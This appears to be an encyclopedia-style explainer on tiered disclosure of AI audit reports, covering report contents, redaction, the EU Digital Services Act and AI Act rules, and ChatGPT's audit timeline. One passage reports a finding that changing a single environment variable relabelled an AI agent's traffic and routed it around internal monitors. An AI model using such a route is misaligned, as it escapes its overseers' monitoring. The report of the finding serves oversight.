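# Tiered disclosure of AI audit reports to regulators, partners and the public

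## What an AI audit report contains and who wants to read it

Tiered disclosure means giving different groups of readers different versions of the same AI audit report, with each group and its version forming a tier. To produce the report, an independent auditor examines an AI company, or one of its systems, against stated requirements and writes up the findings, evidence and methods. The report can contain trade secrets and unfixed security flaws as well as facts that customers and citizens have good reason to want. A regulator might therefore receive the full report, businesses that build on the system might receive the parts relevant to their products, and everyone else might receive a redacted copy or a summary.

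The question became practical in 2026, when Illinois passed a law requiring yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that there are already tensions over publishing those evaluators' findings.

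### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, done to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. The paper uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures the properties of a system or of the company running it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) focuses on how an auditor compares a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations. Measuring how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice is therefore an evaluation, while an audit would check whether the rate is as low as the company promised and whether the company ran the tests its own policy required.

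A developer's own risk report covers much of the same material, but the developer is writing about itself. In audit practice, this is a first-party review. A customer who checks a supplier against a contract carries out a second-party review, and an ostensibly independent reviewer carries out a third-party one. Brundage and colleagues point out that company statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors often have credibility but lack inside knowledge. An audit with deep access is an attempt to get both, but it can fail. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may function no differently from a first-party one when the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

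Government tests are harder to separate from audits. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and developers have fixed some of the problems these bodies found. Officials learn from such tests how a model behaves under pressure, but not necessarily whether the company followed its own procedures. Still, the categories overlap. Raji and colleagues count a drug regulator's review of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit, and Brundage and colleagues list government bodies among possible auditors. For disclosure, the practical difference is that a government tester has the results from the start, while somebody must decide whether the government gets a private auditor's results at all.

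Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding applies to one version of a system, in stated uses and under stated conditions, and should not carry over to the developer's whole brand. This limit matters for every tier of disclosure. They describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts", which leaves the decision to the reader.

### The parts of a report, and which are sensitive

The report contents that Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues recommend fall into roughly seven parts when combined. The sensitivity ratings are approximate, since any part can contain a secret if the auditor writes it in enough detail.

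| Part | What the auditor sets down | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems and risks covered, exclusions and the reasons for them | Low |
| Criteria | The requirements applied, and what counts as enough evidence of meeting them | Low, unless they come from unpublished internal rules |
| Conclusions | The overall result, the level of assurance, any reservations | Low for security, high for reputation |
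| Evidence | Test results, logs, incident records, interviews | High |
| Methods | How the auditor ran the tests, and with what material | Moderate to high |
| Recommendations | What to repair, and what would prove the repair | Moderate, because a list of repairs is also a list of current weaknesses |
| Access limits | What the auditor asked for and did not get | Low for security, often embarrassing |

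The auditor's working papers, which include notes and test records, usually stay outside the report. Brundage and colleagues still want the full report to be detailed enough for a second auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites critiques of early audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which found that a formally complete report can still be weak if its criteria and tests are underspecified.

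*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) ranks four kinds of information by the harm a leak could do. Organisation charts and policies carry little security risk. Written procedures carry more, because someone who knows how a control works can plan a way round it. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive still, since they show how staff bend or bypass the rules under pressure. A leak of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), system logs or detailed test results could do the most harm.

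The reasons for secrecy also differ. The most familiar is protecting trade secrets, since an auditor may see training methods that competitors would pay for. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, observe that training environments are mainly a worry when a company shares them in bulk, so an auditor may be able to work from a sample.

A security weakness can be small enough to describe in one sentence of an audit report. When METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, examined Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found that changing a single environment variable relabelled an AI agent's traffic and routed it around the monitors. An attacker who read that sentence could use the same method until the weakness was fixed.

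Some technical detail is dangerous no matter whose system it comes from. In biosecurity, as Brundage and colleagues note, the test questions and answer keys may themselves contain information that should not circulate widely. Publishing ordinary test questions does less harm, but a developer can train its next model on them, and the test then no longer measures what it was meant to.

Personal data gets in through interviews, message channels and transcripts, often without anyone having asked for it.

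Companies also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues mention that documents may become open to compelled disclosure once a company shares them, which gives its lawyers a reason to share less. They accept narrow redactions of sensitive information but would not let a developer remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The same sentence can be both sensitive and unfavourable, and much of the argument over tiers is about who decides whether a redaction is justified.

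### What each reader has to decide

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) applies a test from financial reporting to AI, under which information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. So a shorter version of an audit report is good enough if its reader would make the same decision with the full report. Judging this requires knowing what the reader is deciding.

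A regulator decides whether to investigate, order a correction or impose a penalty. The company may contest each step, so the regulator needs the audit's evidence as well as its conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to regulators where corrective action is needed, and to courts weighing liability.

A deployer, meaning a business or public body that uses a system someone else developed, decides whether to use it, for which tasks and with what extra safeguards. Brundage and colleagues see two benefits for deployers in a credible audit. Deployers can rely on a shared assessment instead of testing the model themselves, which few have the skill to do, and they gain a record that they took reasonable care, while it is still unclear what the law will count as reasonable. Insurers deciding whether to cover a deployer want similar material. In a general chart of who uses which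 documents, Partnership on AI rates model documentation and incident reports as primary reading for business customers, and the public reports required by particular regulations as of only limited use to them. The chart is based on the organisation's own analysis, not a survey of customers, but it is consistent with the idea that deployers read to learn the risks of operating a system.

Members of the public mostly cannot order a test or renegotiate a contract, but they do decide whether to trust the company and the people overseeing it. A regulator that received a bad report and did nothing also has a reason to hide it. Journalists need enough detail to ask follow-up questions. Researchers need the methods, because without them they can only repeat the auditor's conclusion. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that had missed several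 major violations. Because the audits were confidential, researchers and campaign groups could not check them.

### Ways of making a lesser version, and who controls them

Redaction removes passages from a report and leaves the rest in the auditor's words. If the gaps are marked, readers at least know where something is missing. An extract contains only selected parts of the report, reproduced in full. Kalkar and colleagues would use extracts when an audit draws on information from both a developer and a deployer, so that each party receives the findings about its own system without the other's secrets.

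Whoever writes a summary chooses what to emphasize. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish the summary and the auditor could attest that it is fair. Delaying publication keeps the content intact, but the delay can become permanent. The US board that inspects financial auditors agrees not to publish certain defects if the audit firm fixes them within twelve months. The US Food and Drug Administration combines delay with summary. It releases nothing about a new medical device until it has decided on the application, and then releases only a summary and limited data.

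The developer, the auditor, a regulator or a court could decide how much of an audit report others see. A developer might redact the report or write the summary. It might also hold what Charnock and colleagues call an exit clause, which lets it block the findings so that the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review. An auditor might keep editorial control and hear the developer's objections. A regulator might release parts of the copy it holds, and a court might order disclosure in a lawsuit or restrict who sees the documents. Brundage and colleagues propose resolving disputes over redactions through arbitration, or through a standard-setting body once one exists.

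### One finding in three versions

In a hypothetical case, an auditor finds that a developer released a model with 6 of 40 required safety tests unfinished, and that one of its filters missed 12% of harmful requests in one category.

The regulator needs all of it: the names of the six tests, the rule that made them compulsory, the release date, the date each test ended, who approved the release and what they knew at the time. For the filter, officials need the category, the number of requests the auditor tried, the requests that got through and the status of any fix. With this information, they can repeat the test and judge whether the early release was a breach worth pursuing.

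A company building a school tutor on the model needs the model version, the category, the 12% figure and the test conditions, and the subjects of the six unfinished tests. If the category is self-harm, the company may add its own filter or wait for a fix. A firm that uses the same model to sort invoices may carry on as before. Neither needs the requests that got past the filter or the name of the manager who signed off.

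The public version can briefly report that the developer released the model with 6 of 40 required tests unfinished, and that a filter missed about one in eight harmful requests in one category. Readers would also need to know whether the developer has since finished the tests and repaired the filter, whether it refused the auditor anything, and whether a regulator has the full report. Whether to name the category is debatable, because until the filter is repaired, the name would show attackers where it is weak. After the repair, most of the reason to withhold the name is gone. Researchers would also want the sample size, since a 12% miss rate could mean 3 misses in 25 requests or 600 in 5,000.

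The unfinished tests concern how the company is run. Publishing that part of the finding helps no attacker, though it may hurt the company a good deal. Publishing the filter's failure does create a security risk. If a rule lets a company withhold anything "sensitive" without specifying to whom it is sensitive, the company could hide both parts. A summary can also hide them without any redactions. Its writer could truthfully say that the developer completed 34 of 40 tests before release and that the filter stopped 88% of harmful requests in its weakest category, and most readers would be reassured.

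### An early proposal for a register

Raji and colleagues proposed one of the first tiered schemes for AI audits. They had in mind cases such as HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which commissioned an audit of its product, handled the publicity itself and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results. Under their proposal, every audit would produce a report, which would go on a register. The register would offer summaries either to the public or to vetted readers, and regulators might be entitled to fuller access. Registration would alert regulators to results directly and prevent companies from using contracts to hide bad audits.

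The design is based on a survey of thirteen audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes. All thirteen gave auditors some access to confidential material, but the survey's table marks only four as requiring the results to be published in some form. The evidence on whether publication improves behaviour was mixed. One study found that food businesses complied better once inspection results were public, while others found similar schemes ineffective. The proposal does not specify who writes the summary, who vets the readers or what happens when the company objects.

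There are four competing positions on how much of an AI audit report each reader should see and who should decide. The first is that the whole report should be public, with only limited redactions. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to this. The second is that the authorities should get a confidential full report and everyone else a short summary, and the EU AI Act has the nearest equivalent. The third is that the developer should redact the report for every reader, which is closest to Illinois's audit law. The fourth is that the auditor should decide what the public sees, and it draws on reviews that evaluators have published themselves.

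## The case for publishing the whole report with limited redactions

Supporters of the first position want the public to read the auditor's own report, with passages removed only where publishing them would do specific harm. The European Commission and a coalition of civil-society groups take this view of audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The law predates today's chatbots, but the Commission brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules on 31 August 2026.

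### Why a summary is not enough

Every year, the largest online services must assess the risks they create, and an outside auditor must check whether they met their duties. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on these reports, explains that publishing both the risk assessment and the audit report lets the public compare them. If a company released only its own summary of the audit, the public could not compare its risk assessment with the auditor's own account.

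The Commission adds that journalists, researchers and campaign groups need the reports for any public debate about these risks, so published versions must be as complete as possible. It cites recital 100 in the Act's preamble, under which companies should report "comprehensively" on their risk assessments, and three orders by the Vice-President of the EU's Court of Justice. The orders are fairly weak support because they concerned requests for temporary relief from a different duty, to publish a register of advertisements. They confirm that the Act aims at broad transparency, but not how much of an audit report a company may redact.

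In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Joint Statement Transparency DSA* (2024), a coalition that includes the center's European arm asked companies to publish the full audit report or, failing that, part of it. It also asked whom each company had consulted, how the answers changed its assessment and what it would do differently the next year. One member explained in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Meaningful Transparency of Risk Assessments* that outsiders, including people affected by the risks, must be able to check that an assessment is more than a "tick box" exercise.

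### From the audit to the public copy

The procedure starts with Article 37 of the Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Independent audit*. The article applies to services with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. At least once a year, the company must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance with the Act's main duties and with any codes of conduct it has joined. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

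The company chooses and pays the auditor, which worried Raji and colleagues. To limit the risk of bias, Article 37 bars any auditor that sold the company related services in the year before the audit. The auditor also may not sell the company such services in the year after, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result.

In the report, the auditor must describe what they examined and how, summarise the main findings, list the outsiders consulted and declare any interests. The report ends in an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must add recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out. If the auditor could not examine something, they must explain why.

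A company that receives a report that is not positive has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem.

Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, requires the company to send these documents "without undue delay" to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the country where the company has its EU base. The company must also publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. They consist of the audit report, the implementation report, the results of the company's own risk assessment, the measures it took against the risks and, where relevant, information about its consultations.

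The three months run from the day the auditor delivers the report to the company, so a slow or reluctant regulator cannot delay publication. Because the implementation report comes out at the same time, the company can answer a bad finding in public, which weakens the complaint that readers will see criticism without context.

The Commission wants companies to put the reports on an easily found page and not to prevent users from reading them. HireVue's practice of asking readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement first would probably not meet this standard. Under the Act, deployers get the same version as everyone else.

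### What the 2023 rules on audits add

Article 37 leaves much of the auditor's work undefined. The European Commission filled in the details with a delegated regulation, a secondary law it adopts under powers given by the Act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2023) requires auditors to reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. They must write the report on a common template, without interference from the company, and attach their audit contract. If they test only a sample, they should justify its size and how they chose it.

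The auditor must also reach a separate conclusion on each duty, which is a good argument for publishing more than the overall opinion. Under the regulation, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a company that breached one duty would receive the same overall opinion as a company that breached twenty. Readers could tell the two apart only from the separate conclusions.

"Positive with comments" is even harder to interpret on its own. The auditor bases its criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies to measure its own compliance. The auditor gives this conclusion when the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, and also when the auditor suggests an improvement that has no real effect on the conclusion. A reader who saw only the label could not tell whether the auditor had suggested better record-keeping or had doubts about the standard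 the company set itself.

Publication may also help later auditors. The regulation directs auditors to draw on reports about other companies with similar risks when they plan their work. Someone auditing a chatbot could look up what an earlier auditor tested and where the problems were, which would be impossible if regulators held the only copies.

The Commission received 44 replies when it consulted on a draft. Some auditors wanted a less detailed report, while other respondents stressed the need for comprehensive reports without heavy redactions in the published version. The final text kept the detail but did not change the redaction rules, and under its recital 14 the templates do not affect what Article 42 requires companies to publish. The authorities are therefore sure to receive the detail, but the public sees only what companies leave unredacted.

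### What a company may remove

Article 42(5) allows a company to remove information from the public version on four grounds. It may do so if it considers that publication might

- disclose confidential information belonging to the company or its users,
- cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service,
- undermine public security, or
- harm users.

These words give the company considerable discretion, since it only has to consider that publication *might* have one of these effects. The Commission reads them much more narrowly. Under its guidance, redactions are exceptional and each one needs its own justification.

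The broadest ground is confidentiality, and here the Commission applies a test from an EU court case, *Bank Austria Creditanstalt*. Information counts as confidential only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. Only a limited number of people know it.
2. Disclosing it is liable to cause serious harm to whoever provided it or to someone else.
3. The interest that disclosure would harm is objectively worth protecting, after weighing it against the public interest in publication.

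The hypothetical developer with the six unfinished safety tests might want to redact that finding. The finding meets the first condition because few people know about it, and it may meet the second if customers would leave or sue. It would probably fail the third, because a company's interest in hiding a breach of its own safety requirements is hard to defend against the public's interest in knowing about it. A training method that competitors could copy has a much better chance of meeting all three conditions, especially if readers can understand the auditor's finding without it.

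The developer's leaky filter would fall under a different ground for redaction. Until the developer repairs the filter, naming the category of requests it lets through could create a significant vulnerability or harm users. However, Article 42(5) does not require a company to restore a passage once the reason for removing it has gone.

When a company removes anything, it must send the complete reports to the Commission and the national coordinator with a statement of reasons. The Commission expects the statement to justify every redaction and to show that any passage withheld as confidential meets all three conditions. It rejects generic or partly substantiated claims, and a company cannot declare a whole risk assessment confidential. The Commission's guidance originally mentioned statements of reasons only for risk assessments. It now also mentions audit and implementation reports, although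 Article 42(5) already covered every report in the package.

The Commission also wants companies to make redactions visible, for example by blacking out the text, because readers cannot otherwise tell that anything was removed. In the first round of risk assessments, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*, TikTok and X blacked out blocks of text, while most other companies seemed to publish everything, or at least left no marked gaps. Readers cannot tell whether those unmarked reports are complete.

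The guidance says a company may paraphrase a passage in the public version instead of blacking it out where this is absolutely necessary to protect confidential information. A good paraphrase preserves more meaning than a redaction, but it means the company is rewriting the auditor's findings, and the guidance has no separate rule on marking the rewritten text. Paraphrasing therefore brings back some of the risk of a company-written summary, which publishing the report was supposed to avoid.

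The guidance has force because the Commission may treat redactions it finds unjustified as an infringement of the Act. However, the requirements that redactions be visibly marked and used only exceptionally are the Commission's interpretation. Neither appears in the wording of Article 42(5), so a company could argue that it had followed the law as written.

### When ChatGPT's first audit report is due

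ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot that the European Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and counts it as a search engine because one of the ways it can answer questions is by searching the web. The Commission will supervise it together with Ireland's DSA coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán.

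The European Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI four months from notification to comply with its new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". Dayanc (2026), writing for Anadolu Agency, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, both gave the end of December, which differs by days at most. Stanciuc also reported a four-month period but wrongly put the deadline at the end of November, only three months after the designation.

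The exact day depends on when OpenAI received the decision. The Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023. Their first audit reports were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, depending on when each company acknowledged receipt, which means the companies were notified three to nine days after designation. If OpenAI was notified between 31 August and 9 September 2026, the following deadlines apply.

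| Step | Rule | Latest date for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Duties and first audited period begin | Four months after notification | 31 December 2026 to 9 January 2027 |
| Auditor completes the first report | Within a year of the start of the audited period | Around the turn of 2027 and 2028 |
| OpenAI sends the full report to the authorities | Without undue delay, and within a month of receipt at the latest | End of January to early February 2028 |
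| OpenAI adopts an implementation report, unless the opinion is positive | Within a month of receiving the recommendations | End of January to early February 2028 |
| OpenAI publishes the reports | Within three months of receiving the audit report | End of March to early April 2028 |

The Act requires only that the report be sent to the authorities "without undue delay". The one-month limit comes from the delegated regulation's explanatory memorandum. If the auditor finishes early, all the later dates become earlier too.

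The public will therefore wait about 19 months from designation for the first report. OpenAI has to assess ChatGPT's risks when its duties begin, but it may never have to publish that first assessment. The Commission took the view that the services it designated in 2023 had to publish their 2024 assessments with their 2024 audits, but it only encouraged them to release the earlier assessments.

A bigger uncertainty is how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people are users of ChatGPT's search function, only part of its EU audience. Many conversations involve no web search. The designation does not seem to separate the functions, but there is a precedent for a narrow reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging.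 OpenAI's wording also suggests a narrow reading. Its spokesperson told PYMNTS, in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service" under the Act.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that coverage could be broader, because the Act requires companies to assess risks from their service and its "related systems", which may include the chat function. The delegated regulation would also help an auditor, since it discusses chat functions based on large language models, recommends testing systems in simulated environments and lists adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make the system misbehave. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated in November 2026, still marked the text of the ChatGPT decision as not yet available, so outsiders could not check how the decision defined the service.

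Publishing the whole report cannot make up for a narrow audit. If the audit covers only search, OpenAI could publish the report unredacted and readers would still learn little about how ChatGPT handles, for example, a conversation with a distressed teenager.

The Act gives outsiders one other way to examine the service. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request data from OpenAI to study these risks and judge whether its countermeasures are adequate. A published audit report would help them decide what to ask for, and the data might show where the auditor was wrong.

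### The company makes the first cut

The main objection to the Act's version of this position is that the company decides what to remove. The auditor writes the report without interference, and the company then prepares the public copy. Neither the auditor nor the authorities have to approve the redactions before publication. The company is also not a neutral judge when it applies the confidentiality test, because it has to weigh its own interests against the public's.

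Article 37 contains a stricter standard that could have helped. Where public reporting makes it necessary, the audit report must come with a version free of information that could "reasonably be considered" confidential. An outsider can check whether a redaction is reasonable. But companies rely on Article 42(5) when they redact, and that provision refers to what the company considers confidential.

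The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission in an inquiry about a risk assessment report whether it checks that a company's redactions comply with Article 42(5), and what happens if it finds them excessive.

Under the Commission's guidance, unjustified redactions may be an infringement, which answers the second question. The Commission's broader reply to the objection is that the company redacts the report first, but under supervision. Two authorities hold the complete report and can compare it with the public copy line by line. They also have the company's written reasons, which would be awkward for a company that had used "confidential" to hide an embarrassing finding. Letting the company redact first is also practical, because the Commission has designated 28 services, and each dispute would delay publication if officials had to approve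 every redaction in advance.

The guidance is less detailed on the Ombudsman's first question. It explains what companies must submit in detail, but it does not commit the Commission to reviewing every statement of reasons or set a deadline for doing so. The public cannot easily check the statements itself, because companies send them to the authorities and Article 42 does not require companies to publish them. Readers can see that a passage is missing, but not which of the four grounds the company used. They also cannot count on getting the original from the Commission, which has refused to release its own copy of a risk assessment on the basis of a general presumption that the European Ombudsman criticised.

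The threat of a penalty is credible in general. PPC Land lists fines under the Act of €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. It reports that X was fined for failures over its advertising register, among other breaches, and Temu for poorly assessing the risks from illegal products, but it does not name redacted audit reports as a reason for either fine.

Enforcement is also slow relative to a yearly reporting cycle. The Commission took almost 19 months from opening proceedings against Temu to fining it, and the Act sets no deadline. If OpenAI published an over-redacted report in early April 2028 and the Commission opened a case the same day, at that pace it would decide in November 2029, months after the next year's report was due. A dispute over a few blacked-out paragraphs should be simpler than the Temu case, and a phone call from the Commission might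 settle it, but until then the public would have only the company's version.

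## The case for a confidential full report and a short public summary

Most people could not judge an AI company from its audit report, even an unredacted one. To interpret a test score, they would need to know how the evaluator prompted the model, which safeguards were on and whether the model might have recognised the test. The second position is therefore that an expert authority should get the full report and the public a short summary of its conclusions. The nearest legal equivalent is the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the adaptable models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers of the most advanced ones report confidentially to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and in some cases publish a summary.

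### A ladder of disclosure

Brundage and colleagues make the strongest case for this position. They argue that public information about AI rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. An independent party therefore has to see private material. But companies have good reasons to keep much of that material confidential, and interpreting it takes expertise, so transparency alone cannot tell people how far to trust a company. In many other industries, auditors examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on.

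The paper borrows the transparency-security trade-off from arms control. The facts an inspector needs to verify a promise, such as how a safety filter works, are often the same facts the inspected party needs to protect.

Under the proposal, the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted copy. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The summary should follow a standard format that covers the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions.

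The board is a sensible first reader because it can postpone a release or replace a manager without opening a legal case. Regulators would have less access than under the Digital Services Act, which entitles the Commission to the full report every time.

A short summary is much more useful if it includes the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues define four levels. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level three or four. If the summary states the level, readers can tell without seeing the evidence that "the risk is low" is a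 much weaker claim at level one than at level four.

Readers also need to know when a conclusion stops being valid, since a model update can make it misleading within days. The paper recommends that each finding include its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold.

People who cannot see the evidence have to trust the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to inspect auditors, as one does for financial audits in the US. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also run a public tracker of each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. They concede that an effective body may take time to build, and until then the public has less reason to trust audit conclusions.

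A short public summary can still be specific. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest safer public versions of several facts a developer might reveal about models it uses for its own research. The share of computing power that goes to internal models could expose a developer's strategy, so the developer could publish a normalised figure and give regulators the details. It could tell auditors immediately how an internal model is related to a released one, and tell the public after a short delay. It could also publish the kinds of work it gives its models, such as coding or producing training data, without describing exactly where they fit into its training process.

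These techniques work well for trade secrets, but the paper acknowledges that they work less well for embarrassing facts, because a regulator may still object to what it reads. A high-level summary might also spare the company public criticism it deserves.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation covering how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation (Future of Life Institute, *Article 53*). Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Developers must give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, as the European Commission explains, and they must prepare separate information for companies that build on the model. They do not have to publish the technical documentation.

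According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train each model. The summary can help authors and other copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work, but it does not have to include any safety results.

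Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks and physical threats.

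These duties do not include an independent audit report of the kind the Digital Services Act requires. The developer assesses its own model and reports on its own work. Outside evaluators may contribute, but no independent party has to give an overall opinion on whether the developer complied.

Article 78 of the Act also requires authorities to keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests at stake, including trade secrets, intellectual property, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text for data protection officers, adds that companies should be forthright with the authorities in return, and that the authorities can penalise them for failing to keep or supply the necessary information.

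### What goes into a Model Report

Article 55 does not specify how a developer should report its risk assessment. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. According to the Commission, its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way.

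The table compares the main contents of a Model Report with what the code specifically requires in a public summary.

| Subject | Model Report for the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Estimates of each systemic risk and all relevant test results, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests | A high-level description of the results |
| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Not specified |
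| Safeguards | All safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures | A high-level description |
| Decision to proceed | Why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgement and how it made the decision | Not specified |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, the access they had and why the company chose them | Not specified |
| Next six months | How the company intends to develop the model further and how later versions may differ | Not specified |

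The case for confidentiality is strong for a safeguard's limitations, which are useful to an attacker, and for the six-month plan, which competitors would like to read. It is weaker for the decision to proceed, which a company could often explain without revealing the limitations or the plan.

The samples let officials check how the company interpreted its own tests, but five may be too few to reveal a failure. If the filter in the hypothetical audit missed 12% of harmful requests, five random samples would include no misses about 53% of the time. The Office would need 24 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, and it can ask for more than five. The company must also report the overall result, so an honest report should still show the failure.

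The unfinished tests are harder to detect. A developer that had completed only 34 of its 40 required tests should explain this when it justifies the release, but that would mean reporting its own breach. An auditor would have checked whether all 40 tests were complete.

### When the report is due and what it may leave out

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, but the code does not give officials a set period to read it before release. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the risks that the Office should know about. The interim report does not have to include the test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before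 the Office sees them.

The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a new capability or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. Each update must reach the Office within five business days of the company's final approval.

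The Office must receive the full report unless national security laws that bind the company require redactions. For example, a company might have to withhold classified results from weapons-related tests. It cannot withhold information merely because it is a trade secret. Smaller companies that lack the capacity for a full report may provide less detail.

Outside evaluators supply the most independent evidence in the report. An appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code, requires qualified external evaluators to test the model as well as the company's own staff. The company can skip the external tests if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

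Companies attach the evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A strict contract could keep an evaluator's report out of the AI Office's copy, even though the company would still have to report the results. The code also lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Their work is usually narrower than an audit, because they test what the model can do and seldom examine whether the company followed its own rules.

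### When the public gets a summary

Under Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, signatories have to publish a summary only if, and insofar as, it is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They do not have to publish one for a model that is about as safe as an earlier model, or safer.

A company could read this condition narrowly and argue that publication is not necessary to assess or reduce the risks, because the AI Office already has the full report and the power to act on it. A broader reading is also plausible. The code encourages companies to support research on their models by universities and civil society, and researchers can hardly assess a risk without knowing what the company found. The code also directs signatories to interpret its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours the broader reading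 but doesn't settle the matter.

The company initially judges whether the condition applies. It also decides what to remove from the summary to keep safeguards effective or protect "sensitive commercial information". The measure sets no deadline for publication and does not require the company to mark what it removed or justify the removals to the Office. On paper, the Digital Services Act is stricter on all of these points except the marking of redactions, which only the Commission's guidance covers.

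The measure also sets no length or template for what a signatory publishes, which might be the system card, the safety document that many developers release with a new model. Examples from Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies can be precise about what a model can do and much vaguer about how they use it. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and reported that staff had become four times as productive on average with a preview version. It disclosed little about internal use beyond saying that Mythos had been widely used at the company late in its development. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code requires Model Reports to describe such use but does not specify what the public should learn about it.

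### What the Commission has asked for since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transitional period. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

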